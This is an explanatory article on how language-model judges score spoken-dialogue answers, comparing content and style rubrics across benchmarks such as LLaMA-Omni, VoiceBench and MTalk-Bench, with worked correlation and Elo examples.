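# Scoring spoken-dialogue responses with a language model judge: content and style scales and their reliability

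## What is scored and how a judge model scores it

A spoken-dialogue model, such as those behind voice assistants and telephone agents, takes speech as input and answers in speech. Some use a single network, while others chain a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. To evaluate the answers, developers commonly pass them to a second language model, the judge, which grades them against a rubric of written criteria and score levels. The evaluation of LLaMA-Omni, an open spoken-dialogue model from 2024, used two scores. The content score measures whether the response is relevant, correct and does what the user asked. The style score measures whether the wording suits being spoken aloud, for example by being short and free of lists and symbols.

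### One exchange, from question to score

Suppose a user asks aloud, "What's the placebo phenomenon?", an example from *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The assistant answers with fifteen or twenty seconds of speech. A speech recogniser, very often OpenAI's Whisper, transcribes the recording. The developer's script then combines the transcripts of the question and answer with the rubric into a prompt for the judge.

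Chen and colleagues' rubric for open questions has five levels. A response scores 1 if it is largely irrelevant or wrong, 2 if it only partly answers the question, 3 if it is relevant and mostly accurate but padded, 4 if it is accurate and concise, and 5 if it gives the user exactly what they asked for. The prompt ends with an instruction for the judge, GPT-4o-mini in this 2024 set-up, to output only the score.

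Published pipelines handle transcription differently. Chen and colleagues skipped it because some of the assistants they tested could not speak. They graded the text that each model wrote, although their prompt describes that text as a transcription. A model would therefore lose no marks if its speech synthesiser dropped half the answer. In *WildSpeech-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) transcribed every spoken answer three times with Whisper-large-v3, had GPT-4o mini grade each transcript from 1 to 10, and took the mean.

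A text judge reads a transcript of the response, while an audio judge receives the recording itself. *InteractiveOmni* (2025) includes a prompt for an audio judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rates speech quality and content quality separately.

One grade says little about a model, so the developer repeats the procedure over a test set of M questions and averages the grades S₁ to S_M:

model score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_M) / M

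In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the judge model first checks each response against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria. The grade is the share of criteria the response meets.

Chen and colleagues report average scores on 636 spoken questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests first written for text chatbots. The averages range from 1.95 for a small model called Mini-Omni to 4.80 for a chain of Whisper and GPT-4o. Their overall ranking combines these averages with percentages from other tasks. The published totals are consistent with multiplying the 1–5 average by 20, so a model with the lowest possible grade on every question would still get 20 points out of 100 on that part. The average also doesn't show how the grades are distributed, since 3.0 could come from all 3s or from equal numbers of 1s and 5s.

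### What the older measures miss

Speech engineers used automatic measures before they used language model judges, and papers still report both. *SLAM-Omni* (2024) is typical in reporting a judge's score on the transcript, a word error rate and a predicted naturalness score.

Word error rate is the number of substitutions, omissions and insertions in a transcript divided by the number of words in a reference text. For a spoken-dialogue model, the reference is the model's own written answer. A low rate therefore shows that the speech matches the text, and a useless answer gets a perfect score if it is read clearly. Networks such as UTMOS predict naturalness by estimating the average rating that human listeners would give the sound. *SOVA-Bench* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on everyday instructions, computes both measures and uses a GPT judge to score the content.

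| Model | Word error rate, % (lower is better) | Predicted naturalness | Judge's content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 4.71 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 10.02 | 3.09 | 3.25 |
| Freeze-Omni | 10.96 | 3.46 | 3.20 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 25.92 | 3.66 | 1.68 |
| Moshi | 5.94 | 2.43 | 1.57 |
| Mini-Omni | 10.04 | 3.62 | 1.44 |

Mini-Omni and GLM-4-Voice have nearly the same word error rate, but their content scores are 1.44 and 3.25. Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni tie on naturalness and are just as far apart on content. Moshi has the second-best word error rate of the six models, but Hou and colleagues found much of its output irrelevant to the question. These comparisons assume that the judge's content scores are accurate. Results on trivia questions with known answers give the scores some independent support, at least at the extremes, with Mini-Omni answering 2.42% correctly and LLaMA-Omni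 24.91%.

Question-answering accuracy does measure what a response says, but only when the right answer can be written down beforehand. Even then, string matching can mark a correct answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a reference answer, "Red, Blue and Green", where a model loses the point if it lists the same colours in another order. A request like "How do I cheer up a friend who lost her job?" has no reference answer, and two good replies may share almost no words. Metrics that measure similarity to a reference text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, fail on open questions, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

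Human listeners can grade all of this, but slowly. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to gather about 3,000 votes on six text chatbots' answers to 80 questions. For voice, Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues (2025) collected 21,600 human judgments in *Testing the Testers*, with ten raters per item, to compare just three commercial testing platforms. They estimate that one analyst can grade 30 to 50 conversations a day. At that pace, one person would need 22 to 37 working days to grade a single model on the 1,100 queries in WildSpeech-Bench, although a single exchange is quicker to grade than a whole service call. Some of these researchers work for Evalion, which sells automated testing and came first in their comparison, so they have an interest in making human labour look expensive, but the order of magnitude is believable.

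### Where model judges came from

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic case for using a language model in place of human judges, though other groups were trying the idea at about the same time. They studied text chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They then had GPT-4 judge the same kinds of answers. On first-turn MT-Bench answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert in 85% of cases, and two human experts agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. These results are for a 2023 judge and written answers, and the same paper reports that model judges can favour longer answers and answers shown first.

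The MT-Bench prompt for grading a single answer from 1 to 10 lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. Some speech researchers reused this method unchanged. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes GPT-4 grading a speech version of MT-Bench with prompts written for MT-Bench. Depth and detail may be less desirable in an answer that has to be listened to, and other groups changed the criteria. Chen and colleagues' rubric lowers the score for padding, and Zhang and colleagues worded theirs to avoid rewarding length. From about 2025, researchers also tried using judge models that accept audio. *AudioJudge* (2025) presents this as the speech counterpart of the text method and tests how best to prompt such models.

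Several benchmarks now depend on judge models. VoiceBench covers general knowledge, instruction following and safety, and uses a judge for the open questions. SOVA-Bench and URO-Bench cover both understanding and the spoken reply. WildSpeech-Bench draws most of its questions from real chat logs, and MTalk-Bench tests conversations of several turns. *VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 9,400 test items and uses Qwen2.5-Max to judge the open-ended ones. *S3-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants for science in dialogues of up to 15 turns. *MultiTalk* (2026) tests long conversations among several speakers and checks two judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, against humans. Companies also grade their own service calls this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh and Purwar, 2026) compares GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on telecom and retail conversations.

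### Two things called "style"

The meaning of "style" varies between these papers. In the LLaMA-Omni evaluation, it refers to wording. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it refers to how speech sounds: emotion, volume, pace, emphasis, pitch, and non-verbal elements such as laughter. Other papers call roughly the same properties "paralinguistic" or "acoustic" quality.

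Here *style score* always means a grade for wording, and *delivery* covers everything one has to hear. A response can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a warm, well-paced voice may read out a numbered list with every bracket and asterisk, or a flat, robotic voice may speak a perfectly phrased sentence. Chiang and colleagues also noticed two models that sometimes pronounced the word "sigh" where the instruction called for an actual sigh. A text judge can grade wording but not delivery, so a "style" result computed from plain transcripts measures only wording.

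### Correlation, for single responses and for whole systems

The first step in deciding whether to trust a judge model's grades is to compare them with human grades for the same responses. Researchers usually report this comparison as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means there is no such relation, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

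Pearson's correlation, r, is calculated from the scores themselves. For each response, the difference between the judge's score and the judge's average is multiplied by the difference between the human score and the human average. The sum of these products is divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. r is high when the judge's scores, plotted against the human scores, lie close to a rising straight line. A constant offset does not change r, so a judge that gives every response exactly one point more than the humans do still has r = 1. A high r therefore does not mean that a judge's score of 4.2 is the grade a person would have given.

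Spearman's correlation, written ρ, applies the same calculation to ranks. Without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of things ranked and d is the difference between the two ranks of one of them. The six models in the table above can serve as practice. Rank them by predicted naturalness and again by the judge's content score, and the squared differences add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/210 = −0.14. Ranking by word error rate, lowest first, gives 0.37 against the content score. Six models are too few to make either number firm, but neither measure looks like a usable stand-in for a content grade.

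A correlation between judge and human scores should also be reported with its level, either item or system. Item-level agreement is how well the judge's scores match human scores on individual responses. System-level agreement is how well the judge's ranking of systems matches the human ranking when each system's scores are averaged. An invented example with four systems and three questions shows how much the two can differ.

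| System | Human scores | Human mean | Judge scores | Judge mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 |
| B | 4, 2, 4 | 3.3 | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 |
| C | 3, 1, 4 | 2.7 | 4, 1, 3 | 2.7 |
| D | 1, 3, 2 | 2.0 | 3, 1, 2 | 2.0 |

The judge and the human give each system the same mean score, so system-level agreement is perfect (ρ = 1). But they give the same score to only four of the twelve responses and differ by two points on six. Pearson's r over the twelve pairs is 0.28. The judge scores some responses too high and others too low, and these errors cancel out in the averages. One could use this judge to pick the best of the four systems, but not to find bad answers to repair or train on.

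Real data show a milder version of the same gap. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants in text dialogue, compares its judge with human ratings of 360 dialogues. For coherence, item-level agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But among pairs of systems that the human ratings clearly separated, the judge ranked 84.3% in the same order as the humans did. Reporting only system-level agreement can therefore make a judge look better than it is at scoring individual responses. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) notes that a strong correlation in earlier work in its field was for rankings of systems, not individual responses.

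Either coefficient can be computed at either level, so its name does not show which level was used. When item-level figures pool responses from several systems, differences between the systems also raise the correlation. These differences produce the 0.28 in the invented example, since subtracting each system's mean from its scores lowers r to −0.15. Chiang and colleagues pool 80 delivery scores in this way, 20 from each of four models, one of which was much better than the rest.

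## Writing the content scale and the style scale

The first version of *LLaMA-Omni* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, September 2024) includes complete scales for content and style. A revised version replaces them with a single score. Both versions use the same test set and judge, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what a developer loses by merging the scales.

### Two scores, then one

Fang and colleagues tested four models on 199 instructions. They took these from two parts of AlpacaEval whose questions they considered suitable for speech, dropped anything about mathematics or code, and converted the rest to audio with a speech synthesiser. The judge, GPT-4o, received the transcribed instruction and the response as text. In the prompt, they explained that the setting was spoken interaction and described every level of both scales, roughly as follows.

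| Score | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely irrelevant or wrong, or does not address the question | Poorly suited to speech: contains lists, or is too complex or disjointed to follow |
| 2 | Somewhat relevant, but inaccurate or incomplete | Somewhat suitable, but too long, too short or awkwardly phrased |
| 3 | Relevant and mostly accurate, but may be wordy or include needless detail | Generally suitable, with minor problems of length, clarity or fluency |
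| 4 | Relevant, accurate and concise | Appropriate length, clear language, natural flow |
| 5 | Exceptionally relevant, accurate and to the point | Ideal length, highly clear, easy to follow by ear |

GPT-4o returned the two numbers without an explanation.

Under the prompt in the revised version, the judge gives one score from 1 to 5, considering helpfulness, relevance, fluency and suitability for speech interaction. The prompt doesn't specify how much each factor should count or describe a 2 or a 4. It also omits conciseness, which separates a content score of 3 from a 4 in the first version.

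The next table shows both sets of scores for the models' written answers, before any speech synthesis. SpeechGPT and LLaMA-Omni can produce speech themselves, while SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio accept speech but reply in text.

| Model | Content, first version | Style, first version | Mean of the two | Single score, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 2.59 | 3.15 | 2.87 | 2.98 |
| SALMONN | 2.57 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 3.44 |
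| Qwen2-Audio | 2.73 | 2.64 | 2.69 | 3.47 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.23 | 3.81 | 3.52 | 3.99 |

With separate content and style scores, a developer can see what to repair. Qwen2-Audio has the second-best content score and the worst style score, a difference that the single score of 3.47 does not show. Fang and colleagues attribute the low style score to formatted text and redundant explanations. Someone building a product on Qwen2-Audio would therefore start by changing how it words its answers, which is easier than replacing the model.

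Two scores also let the developer decide how much each one matters. Suppose the choice is between SpeechGPT and Qwen2-Audio, and content gets a weight w between 0 and 1. SpeechGPT is ahead by 0.51 on style and behind by 0.14 on content, so its overall lead is

0.51(1 − w) − 0.14w = 0.51 − 0.65w

SpeechGPT wins if content counts for less than about 78% of the total. A team building a medical information line might well set the content weight w higher than that, while a team building a chatty companion might not. A judge that gives only one score applies its own weighting, which nobody can see and which may change from one question to the next.

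The single score here is not a weighted average of the two earlier scores. SpeechGPT beats SALMONN on both original scales, though only by 0.02 on content, so no weighting could put SALMONN ahead, yet SALMONN leads by 0.46 on the single score. For three of the four models, the single score is also higher than both separate scores. A plausible explanation is that SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which tend to give long answers, regained points once the prompt no longer called for conciseness.

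This is suggestive at best, because the scores in the two versions come from separate runs, GPT-4o may have changed between them, and neither version reports how much the scores vary when the judge scores the same answers again. The models' answers probably did not change, since the sample answers printed in the two versions are identical.

The human evaluation in the revised version doesn't show which prompt ranked the models better. Fang and colleagues asked five people to compare spoken answers from LLaMA-Omni with those from SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, using 20 instructions for each pairing. LLaMA-Omni won more often than it lost on both helpfulness and naturalness, but the comparison left out SpeechGPT, the model whose rank changed. Naturalness meant the fluency and quality of the speech, which is largely delivery, so no one rated the wording separately.

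### Four answers to one question

Both versions print the four models' answers to "How do I wrap a present neatly?" without scores. The scores below are illustrative and come from reading the answers against the 2024 scales. GPT-4o might have scored them differently. The durations assume 2.73 words per second, the rate Fang and colleagues measured for LLaMA-Omni's speech.

| Model | Words | Time to speak | Content (illustrative) | Style (illustrative) |
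|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | about 350 | 2 min 10 s | 3 | 1 |
| SALMONN | about 100 | 37 s | 2 | 3 |
| SpeechGPT | about 50 | 19 s | 2 | 4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 50 | 19 s | 4 | 4 |

Qwen2-Audio responds with eight numbered steps, including line breaks and a parenthesis, followed by some encouragement. It scores 1 for style because the scale gives lists as a reason for that score. The content has two faults that are easy to miss when skimming. The response tells the user to add decorations in step six, before wrapping the gift in step seven, and it leaves out taping the paper shut. Most of the advice is still usable, so the content scores 3.

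SALMONN's answer is plain prose and could be spoken as it stands, though it is somewhat long. But its instructions can't be followed, because the user is supposed to fold the paper in half twice after the present is already inside it.

The SpeechGPT and LLaMA-Omni responses have almost the same number of words. SpeechGPT's response covers creasing the paper, folding it around the present and tying the ends with ribbon. It is easy to follow by ear, but it doesn't explain how to fold or fasten the sides, and the user had asked how to wrap the present neatly. LLaMA-Omni's response covers folding, creasing, taping, aligning the edges and smoothing the paper. It gets a 4 for content because it doesn't mention cutting the paper to size. It also gets a 4 for style because its opening sentence packs five instructions into 33 words.

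Content and style scores differ most clearly for SpeechGPT and Qwen2-Audio. SpeechGPT's answer is well worded but its advice is thin, and averaging the two scores to 3 makes it look middling. Qwen2-Audio's answer is stronger in content than in style, which its average of 2 doesn't show.

The example also shows a flaw in the two-scale prompt, which penalizes length twice. If an editor put Qwen2-Audio's steps in the right order and added the tape but left the length alone, everything in the answer would be correct, yet its content score could not rise above 3 because level 4 requires conciseness. The excess length would also count against it on the style scale. A content score of 3 could therefore mean either small errors or too many words, and a developer who sees a low content average can't tell whether to fix the model's facts or shorten its answers.

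### Describing the levels in words

A scale is anchored when the rubric describes what kind of response earns each score. The first LLaMA-Omni prompt anchors all five scores, but the revised prompt anchors none. When two people disagree about a score on an anchored scale, they can at least point to the sentence they read differently. Human raters can also use the same descriptions as the judge, which makes a later comparison of their scores fairer.

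Anchors can be too vague to separate adjacent scores. In the 2024 content scale, the main difference between a 4 and a 5 is the word "exceptionally", which gives a language model judge or a human rater little basis for choosing between them.

Later work still uses similar content scales, however. The five levels that Chen and colleagues use for the open questions in VoiceBench are close to the original. The main scale in *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model that listens continuously, speaks, and writes text on a screen at the same time, is also close to it. The judge is now GPT-5, but its prompt opens with the same sentence as the 2024 prompt, and the overall quality scale again requires conciseness from level 4 upwards. Two further prompts cover naturalness and factual accuracy, each with five described levels.

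Scoring factual accuracy separately is useful because a low score can then only mean that the reply is inaccurate. The naturalness scale is harder to use because GPT-5 sees only a transcript, yet the lowest level describes a "robotic" reply and the highest describes one that could pass for spontaneous talk.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that including "concise" in a scale makes a judge reward short answers. They scored their model's spoken text alone, and then its spoken and written text together. The training data called for spoken replies about 30% to 40% as long as the written ones, so the combined text should be several times longer than the spoken text. It still scored higher on two VoiceBench sets of open questions, with 4.10 against 3.53 on CommonEval and 4.22 against 3.40 on WildVoice. The combined text may have deserved the higher scores, since it could include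 information that the spoken text left out. But if it lost points for its length, it lost fewer than it gained from the added content.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation*, built their scale differently. Their system plays an English teacher who chats with Chinese schoolchildren, and the judge is GPT-5.1. For each criterion, the judge starts from a base score, adds or subtracts points for listed features, and keeps the result between 1 and 5:

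- Topic relevance starts at 5. The response loses 1 point for a slight digression, 2 for not matching the topic and 3 for being completely off topic.
- Task completion starts at 3. The response loses 1 point if it asks no question, has the wrong length or breaks another instruction, 2 for symbols that a person would not say, and 4 for any Chinese. It gains 1 for summarising or extending what the pupil said, or 2 for doing so very well.
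- Information richness starts at 3 and rises to 4 for one or two extra pieces of information and to 5 for three or more.
- Topic guidance gives 3 for a yes-or-no question, 4 for a question about a fact and 5 for a question that takes some thought.

A general rule in the same prompt asks for natural spoken English without written conventions such as explanatory brackets or "A/B".

A reply that sums up what the pupil said, asks nothing and contains a stray symbol gets a task completion score of 3 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 1. The prompt requires the judge to give a reason for each score, so a developer can check the arithmetic and see which faults lowered the score. The scheme resembles a list of yes-or-no criteria, except that the writer of the rubric has also decided how many points to deduct for each fault.

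Richness and guidance start at a base score of 3 and the rubric lists no deductions for them, so they can't fall below 3. One trained model's richness average of 3.28 is therefore close to the lowest possible result. Relevance starts at 5, and it barely separates the eight models and variants in the main comparison, which all score between 4.94 and 4.99. Averaging the four criteria therefore mixes numbers that cover different parts of the range.

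The richness criterion also shows how much a good scale depends on the product. It gives points for extra information because a teacher is supposed to keep the conversation going, while the 2024 content scale would take points off for needless detail. A separate word limit for each pupil level keeps the replies short.

Yuan and colleagues checked their approach on 100 samples with four human annotators, who used the same criteria. GPT-5.1 ranked four models in the same order as the humans did, but its average scores were 0.26 to 0.40 points lower. This result supports using the scores to rank models, but it is little evidence for relying on the score of a single reply. It also doesn't show that deductions work better than an ordinary scale with a description of each level, because the study didn't compare two rubrics.

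In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) score content and wording on a single scale, with content taking priority. A response with fundamental errors gets 1. One with partial errors, incoherent Japanese or a needless refusal gets 2. A response that is accurate but in a written style, with bullet points, web addresses or phrases like "as shown below", gets 3. A response must be accurate and in natural spoken Japanese to get 4, and also especially easy to listen to, with short sentences and conversational touches, to get 5.

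The ladder avoids the main fault of the revised LLaMA-Omni prompt, because good wording can never make up for a wrong answer. In the wrapping example, Qwen2-Audio would score at most 3, or 2 if the judge treats the misplaced steps as partial errors. But the ladder does not distinguish good wording from bad once an answer contains an error. SpeechGPT's thin but well-phrased reply also has no obvious score, because nothing in it is exactly false.

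The scales score the same fault quite differently. The table shows how each would score a correct but padded answer set out as a list with symbols.

| Scale | Result |
|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, first version | Content 3, style 1 |
| Fang and colleagues, revised version | Left to the judge |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, overall quality | 3 for the padding; the list is not mentioned |
| Yuan and colleagues, task completion | Loses 2 points for symbols and 1 for length |
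| Zhao and colleagues | 3 |

A score of 3 out of 5 in one paper can't be compared with a 3 out of 5 in another, even when both papers describe the score as response quality.

### Does the style scale reward its own training recipe?

Fang and colleagues trained LLaMA-Omni on about 200,000 examples, with answers written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The answers had to spell out numbers as words and leave out anything a speech synthesiser can't pronounce, such as parentheses and ordered lists. They also had to be "very concise and to the point". The scoring scales reward similar qualities. On the style scale, answers with lists score 1 and answers of ideal length score 5, and the top level of the content scale repeats the phrase "to the point".

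The same researchers decided what makes a good spoken answer, trained LLaMA-Omni to produce it, and told the judge to reward it. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio were not trained this way. On written answers, LLaMA-Omni leads Qwen2-Audio by 1.17 points on style and by 0.50 on content. A sceptic could say the style result confirms only that the training worked, not that listeners prefer such answers.

Training a model for a goal and then measuring whether it got there is normal practice, but the result means something to users only if there are separate grounds for the goal. For LLaMA-Omni, those grounds come from the nature of speech, not from the model. Listeners can't hear a bullet point, and a synthesiser has to skip it or read out something odd. They also can't skim or glance back at a previous line, so a two-minute answer is harder on them than a long paragraph is on a reader.

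Work by Zhao and colleagues partly supports this reply. They tried to make a Japanese model's answers "speech-worthy", meaning concise, conversational and free of anything that can't be said aloud. Their main method was preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. One of their three training sets, SpeechPref, contains preferences from people who listened to synthesised versions of the answers, so the goal has some basis in what people like to hear, independent of any judge model's rubric.

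For testing, Zhao and colleagues built SpokenElyza from a set of 100 Japanese tasks. They removed tasks that make no sense in speech, such as editing a string of text, and had a language model rewrite the reference answers in a spoken style. A native speaker then listened to each rewritten answer and corrected it where necessary. The final set has 34 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, applied the five-level scale described above.

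Zhao and colleagues also gave the untrained model a system prompt asking for spoken-style answers, so they could separate the effect of training from the effect of prompting. The LLaMA-Omni evaluation lacks this comparison.

| Model | Words per answer | Unpronounceable characters | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 326 | 13.46% | 2.91 |
| Original model with spoken-style prompt | 66 | 3.69% | 2.94 |
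| Trained model | 302 | 12.65% | 2.97 |
| Trained model with spoken-style prompt | 78 | 3.24% | 3.44 |

The prompt alone cut the answers to a fifth of their length and removed most of the symbols, yet the score barely changed. If the judge had only been rewarding short, clean text, the second row should have scored much higher. Zhao and colleagues suspect that prompting alone made the answers too short, and that the trained model gave more complete ones. This fits the scoring scale, on which an inaccurate answer can't score 3 or higher however well it is phrased.

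After training, the average score on 36 questions judged by the usual written-style criteria fell from 3.97 to 3.78. The drop is consistent with spoken and written answers needing different wording, but a slight loss of ability could also explain it.

The circularity remains, however. For two of the three training sets, a language model, gpt-oss-120B, scored candidate answers for how well they suited speech, and those scores decided which answers the trained model learned to prefer. People shaped part of the training data and checked the reference answers, but another language model gave the final scores. The gain of 0.50 between the second and fourth rows is a total of 17 points over 34 questions. Japanese may also be a favourable case, because its spoken and written forms differ more than those of many other languages.

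On this evidence, penalising symbols and lists is safe. Preferring shorter answers is also reasonable, but no one has shown what length is ideal, so an instruction to reward "ideal length" gives the judge no clear standard. A developer comparing a specially trained model with others should give all of them the same instruction to answer for speech. Otherwise, the style score may mostly reflect which models were trained or told to do so. People also need to listen to a sample of the answers. For practical questions, they could then try to repeat the steps, which would test directly whether short answers are easier to take in.

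### A model pair of scales

The two scales below score content and style separately, as the first LLaMA-Omni prompt does, and are meant to avoid the faults described above. A team would need to compare their scores with human ratings before relying on them.

| Score | Content: what the response says | Style: how it is worded for the ear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misses the request, refuses a harmless one, or gets the main answer wrong | Needs a screen: relies on lists, tables, symbols, links or phrases such as "see below" |
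| 2 | Addresses the request, but an error or gap means the user couldn't rely on it | Could be spoken, but listeners would lose the thread because of tangled sentences or far too much material |
| 3 | Gets the main point right, but the user would have to correct or ask about something important | Can be followed, but one part needs a second hearing or adds nothing |
| 4 | Correct and complete apart from a small detail | Easy to follow at first hearing, apart from a stiff or unnecessary phrase |
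| 5 | Correct throughout, and does everything the user asked | Easy to follow at first hearing, phrased as a person would say it, with nothing to cut |

Excess length lowers only the style score. The corrected version of Qwen2-Audio's wrapping instructions would now get 5 for content and 1 for style, so a developer could see that only the wording needs work. The content prompt should specify that unnecessary material lowers the score if it is false but not if it is true.

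The 2024 style scale takes points off for answers that are too short, but this penalty belongs under content because the user's problem is the missing information. Levels 2 to 4 of the content scale differ in how much the missing information matters. SpeechGPT's wrapping answer would get about 2 for content and still get 4 for style.

The levels describe what happens to the user or listener, because words like "highly" and "exceptionally" don't show a judge where one level ends and the next begins. "Needs a second hearing" still requires judgement, but a human rater can check it by playing the answer once. LLaMA-Omni's opening sentence, with its five instructions, probably drops from a 4 to a 3 by that test.

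Neither scale sets a word limit, because a recipe takes longer to say than a weather report. If a product has a limit, the prompt should state it, as Yuan and colleagues do for each level of pupil. A short program can count words and symbols more reliably than a judge, so it makes sense to report those counts next to the style score. The program should run on the model's original text, because a transcript of the speech may omit the symbols.

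The style prompt should also tell a text judge to ignore how the voice might sound, because words like "robotic" and "expressive" can lead it to guess about delivery.

It is better to ask for the two scores in separate prompts. When GPT-4o produced both at once, its assessment of the content could affect its style score. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), which tests the language model inside telephone-style voice agents, similarly grades each call with three evaluators, each given only the evidence needed for its decision. For the scales above, the content judge might receive a reference answer or a list of facts, while the style judge would receive only the response and the request, which it needs to tell whether a long answer was called for. Separate prompts roughly double the number of judge calls, which may matter for a large test set.

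Each prompt should ask for a one-sentence reason before the score. Language models write from left to right, so a reason written after the score can't influence it. The naturalness and accuracy prompts of Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the score first. The order matters less for judges that reason at length before answering, but a written reason still helps anyone looking into a surprising score.

Finally, evaluators should publish the two averages separately. If they need a single ranking, they should state the rule for combining the averages before anyone sees the results. They could use a weighted average with a stated weight, or follow the priority in the Japanese ladder by ranking responses on content first and counting style only for those with a content score of at least 3. The second rule keeps a pleasantly worded wrong answer from ranking above a clumsy correct one.

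## Choosing between graded scores, yes/no criteria and comparisons

The scales in the previous section produce graded scores, where the judge reads one response and gives it a number. Developers can also give the judge a list of yes/no criteria to check, or show it two responses and ask which is better. The choice of method affects how many judge calls an evaluation needs, what the results can show, and how closely the judge matches human raters.

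### What each form asks and costs

A judge giving graded scores needs a fixed idea of what a 3 or a 4 looks like and has to apply it to every response. Yes/no criteria break the task into smaller decisions, such as whether the response names the right date, and a script turns the answers into a percentage. A comparison requires no fixed standard, because the judge assesses the two responses against each other.

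| Form | Calls per question for n systems | For 11 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Graded score | n | 11 |
| Yes/no criteria, all in one prompt | n | 11 |
| Comparison of every pair, in both orders | n(n − 1) | 110 |
| Comparison with one baseline system, in both orders | 2(n − 1) | 20 |

The number of judge calls grows quickly when every pair of answers is compared. MTalk-Bench has 270 dialogues and 11 entries in its main results table, so giving each answer one graded score would take 2,970 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 29,700. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts six comparisons for four responses, against four scores, with each pair judged in only one order. Developers therefore often compare only a sample of pairs, or compare each system with a single baseline. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025)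 ranked 13 systems by how often each beat GPT-4o-Audio.

Yes/no criteria are inexpensive to run, but writing them is slow if every question needs its own. For MTalk-Bench, Du and colleagues had a language model draft criteria for each dialogue. Annotators reviewed more than 1,350 of them and accepted about 92%.

A developer can compare this month's average graded score with last month's, as long as the judge and prompt stay the same. Yes/no criteria also allow this, and they show which requirement a response missed. Comparisons only rank the systems that took part. If both answers are useless, one can still win, and a new system can't be ranked until the judge has compared it with some of the others.

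### One response through MTalk-Bench

Du and colleagues applied both yes/no criteria and comparisons to the same spoken dialogues. A third of the dialogues test how well a system handles meaning, which is close to what a content score measures. The rest test how well it handles vocal cues, such as a worried tone, and background sound. Human raters and three audio models from 2025 (GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Omni-Turbo) judged the audio of the answers.

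The criteria have three levels: general criteria apply to every response, dimension-specific criteria apply to every dialogue in one dimension (meaning, vocal cues or background sound), and sample-specific criteria apply to a single dialogue. In one dialogue, judging from its criteria, the user wants a casual but persuasive way to invite family to a barbecue, then worries about the weather and asks for bullet points. Suppose a system replies: "Just say the grill's under cover, so rain won't spoil it. And tell your friends to come hungry!" The criteria below are paraphrased, and the verdicts are illustrative.

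| Level | Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Is on topic and answers the latest turn | 1 |
| General | Is grammatical and easy to understand | 1 |
| Dimension | Recalls and uses what the user said earlier | 0 |
| Dimension | Stays consistent with the conversation | 1 |
| Sample | Takes "this" to mean the worry about the weather | 1 |
| Sample | Takes "them" to mean the family | 0 |
| Sample | Covers both the persuasive wording and the weather | 1 |
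| Sample | Gives the bullet points the user asked for | 0 |

With N criteria, each scored s = 1 or 0, the response's score is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N = 5/8 = 0.625

which the benchmark reports as 62.5.

The list in the example has some weaknesses. Saying "friends" instead of "family" is one mistake, but it loses two points, and a strict judge could deduct a third point for inconsistency. All criteria have equal weight, so correct grammar earns as many points as understanding the request. The bullet-point criterion follows the user's request, but it rewards something the style scales described earlier penalise.

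For the comparisons, a rater hears two systems' answers to the same dialogue, learns which ability is being tested, and has to pick a winner. Du and colleagues convert the results into Elo ratings, a method from chess. Every system starts at 1000. If system A has rating R_A and meets system B with rating R_B, A's expected result is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and its new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

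where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K, which controls the size of each step, is 4.

Suppose the system with the barbecue answer has a rating of 1000 and its opponent has 1040. The expected result is 1/(1 + 10^0.1) = 0.44. A win raises the rating by 4 × 0.56, to 1002.2, and a loss lowers it to 998.2. A narrow win raises the rating as much as a decisive one, and the confusion over "them" can't be recovered from the rating.

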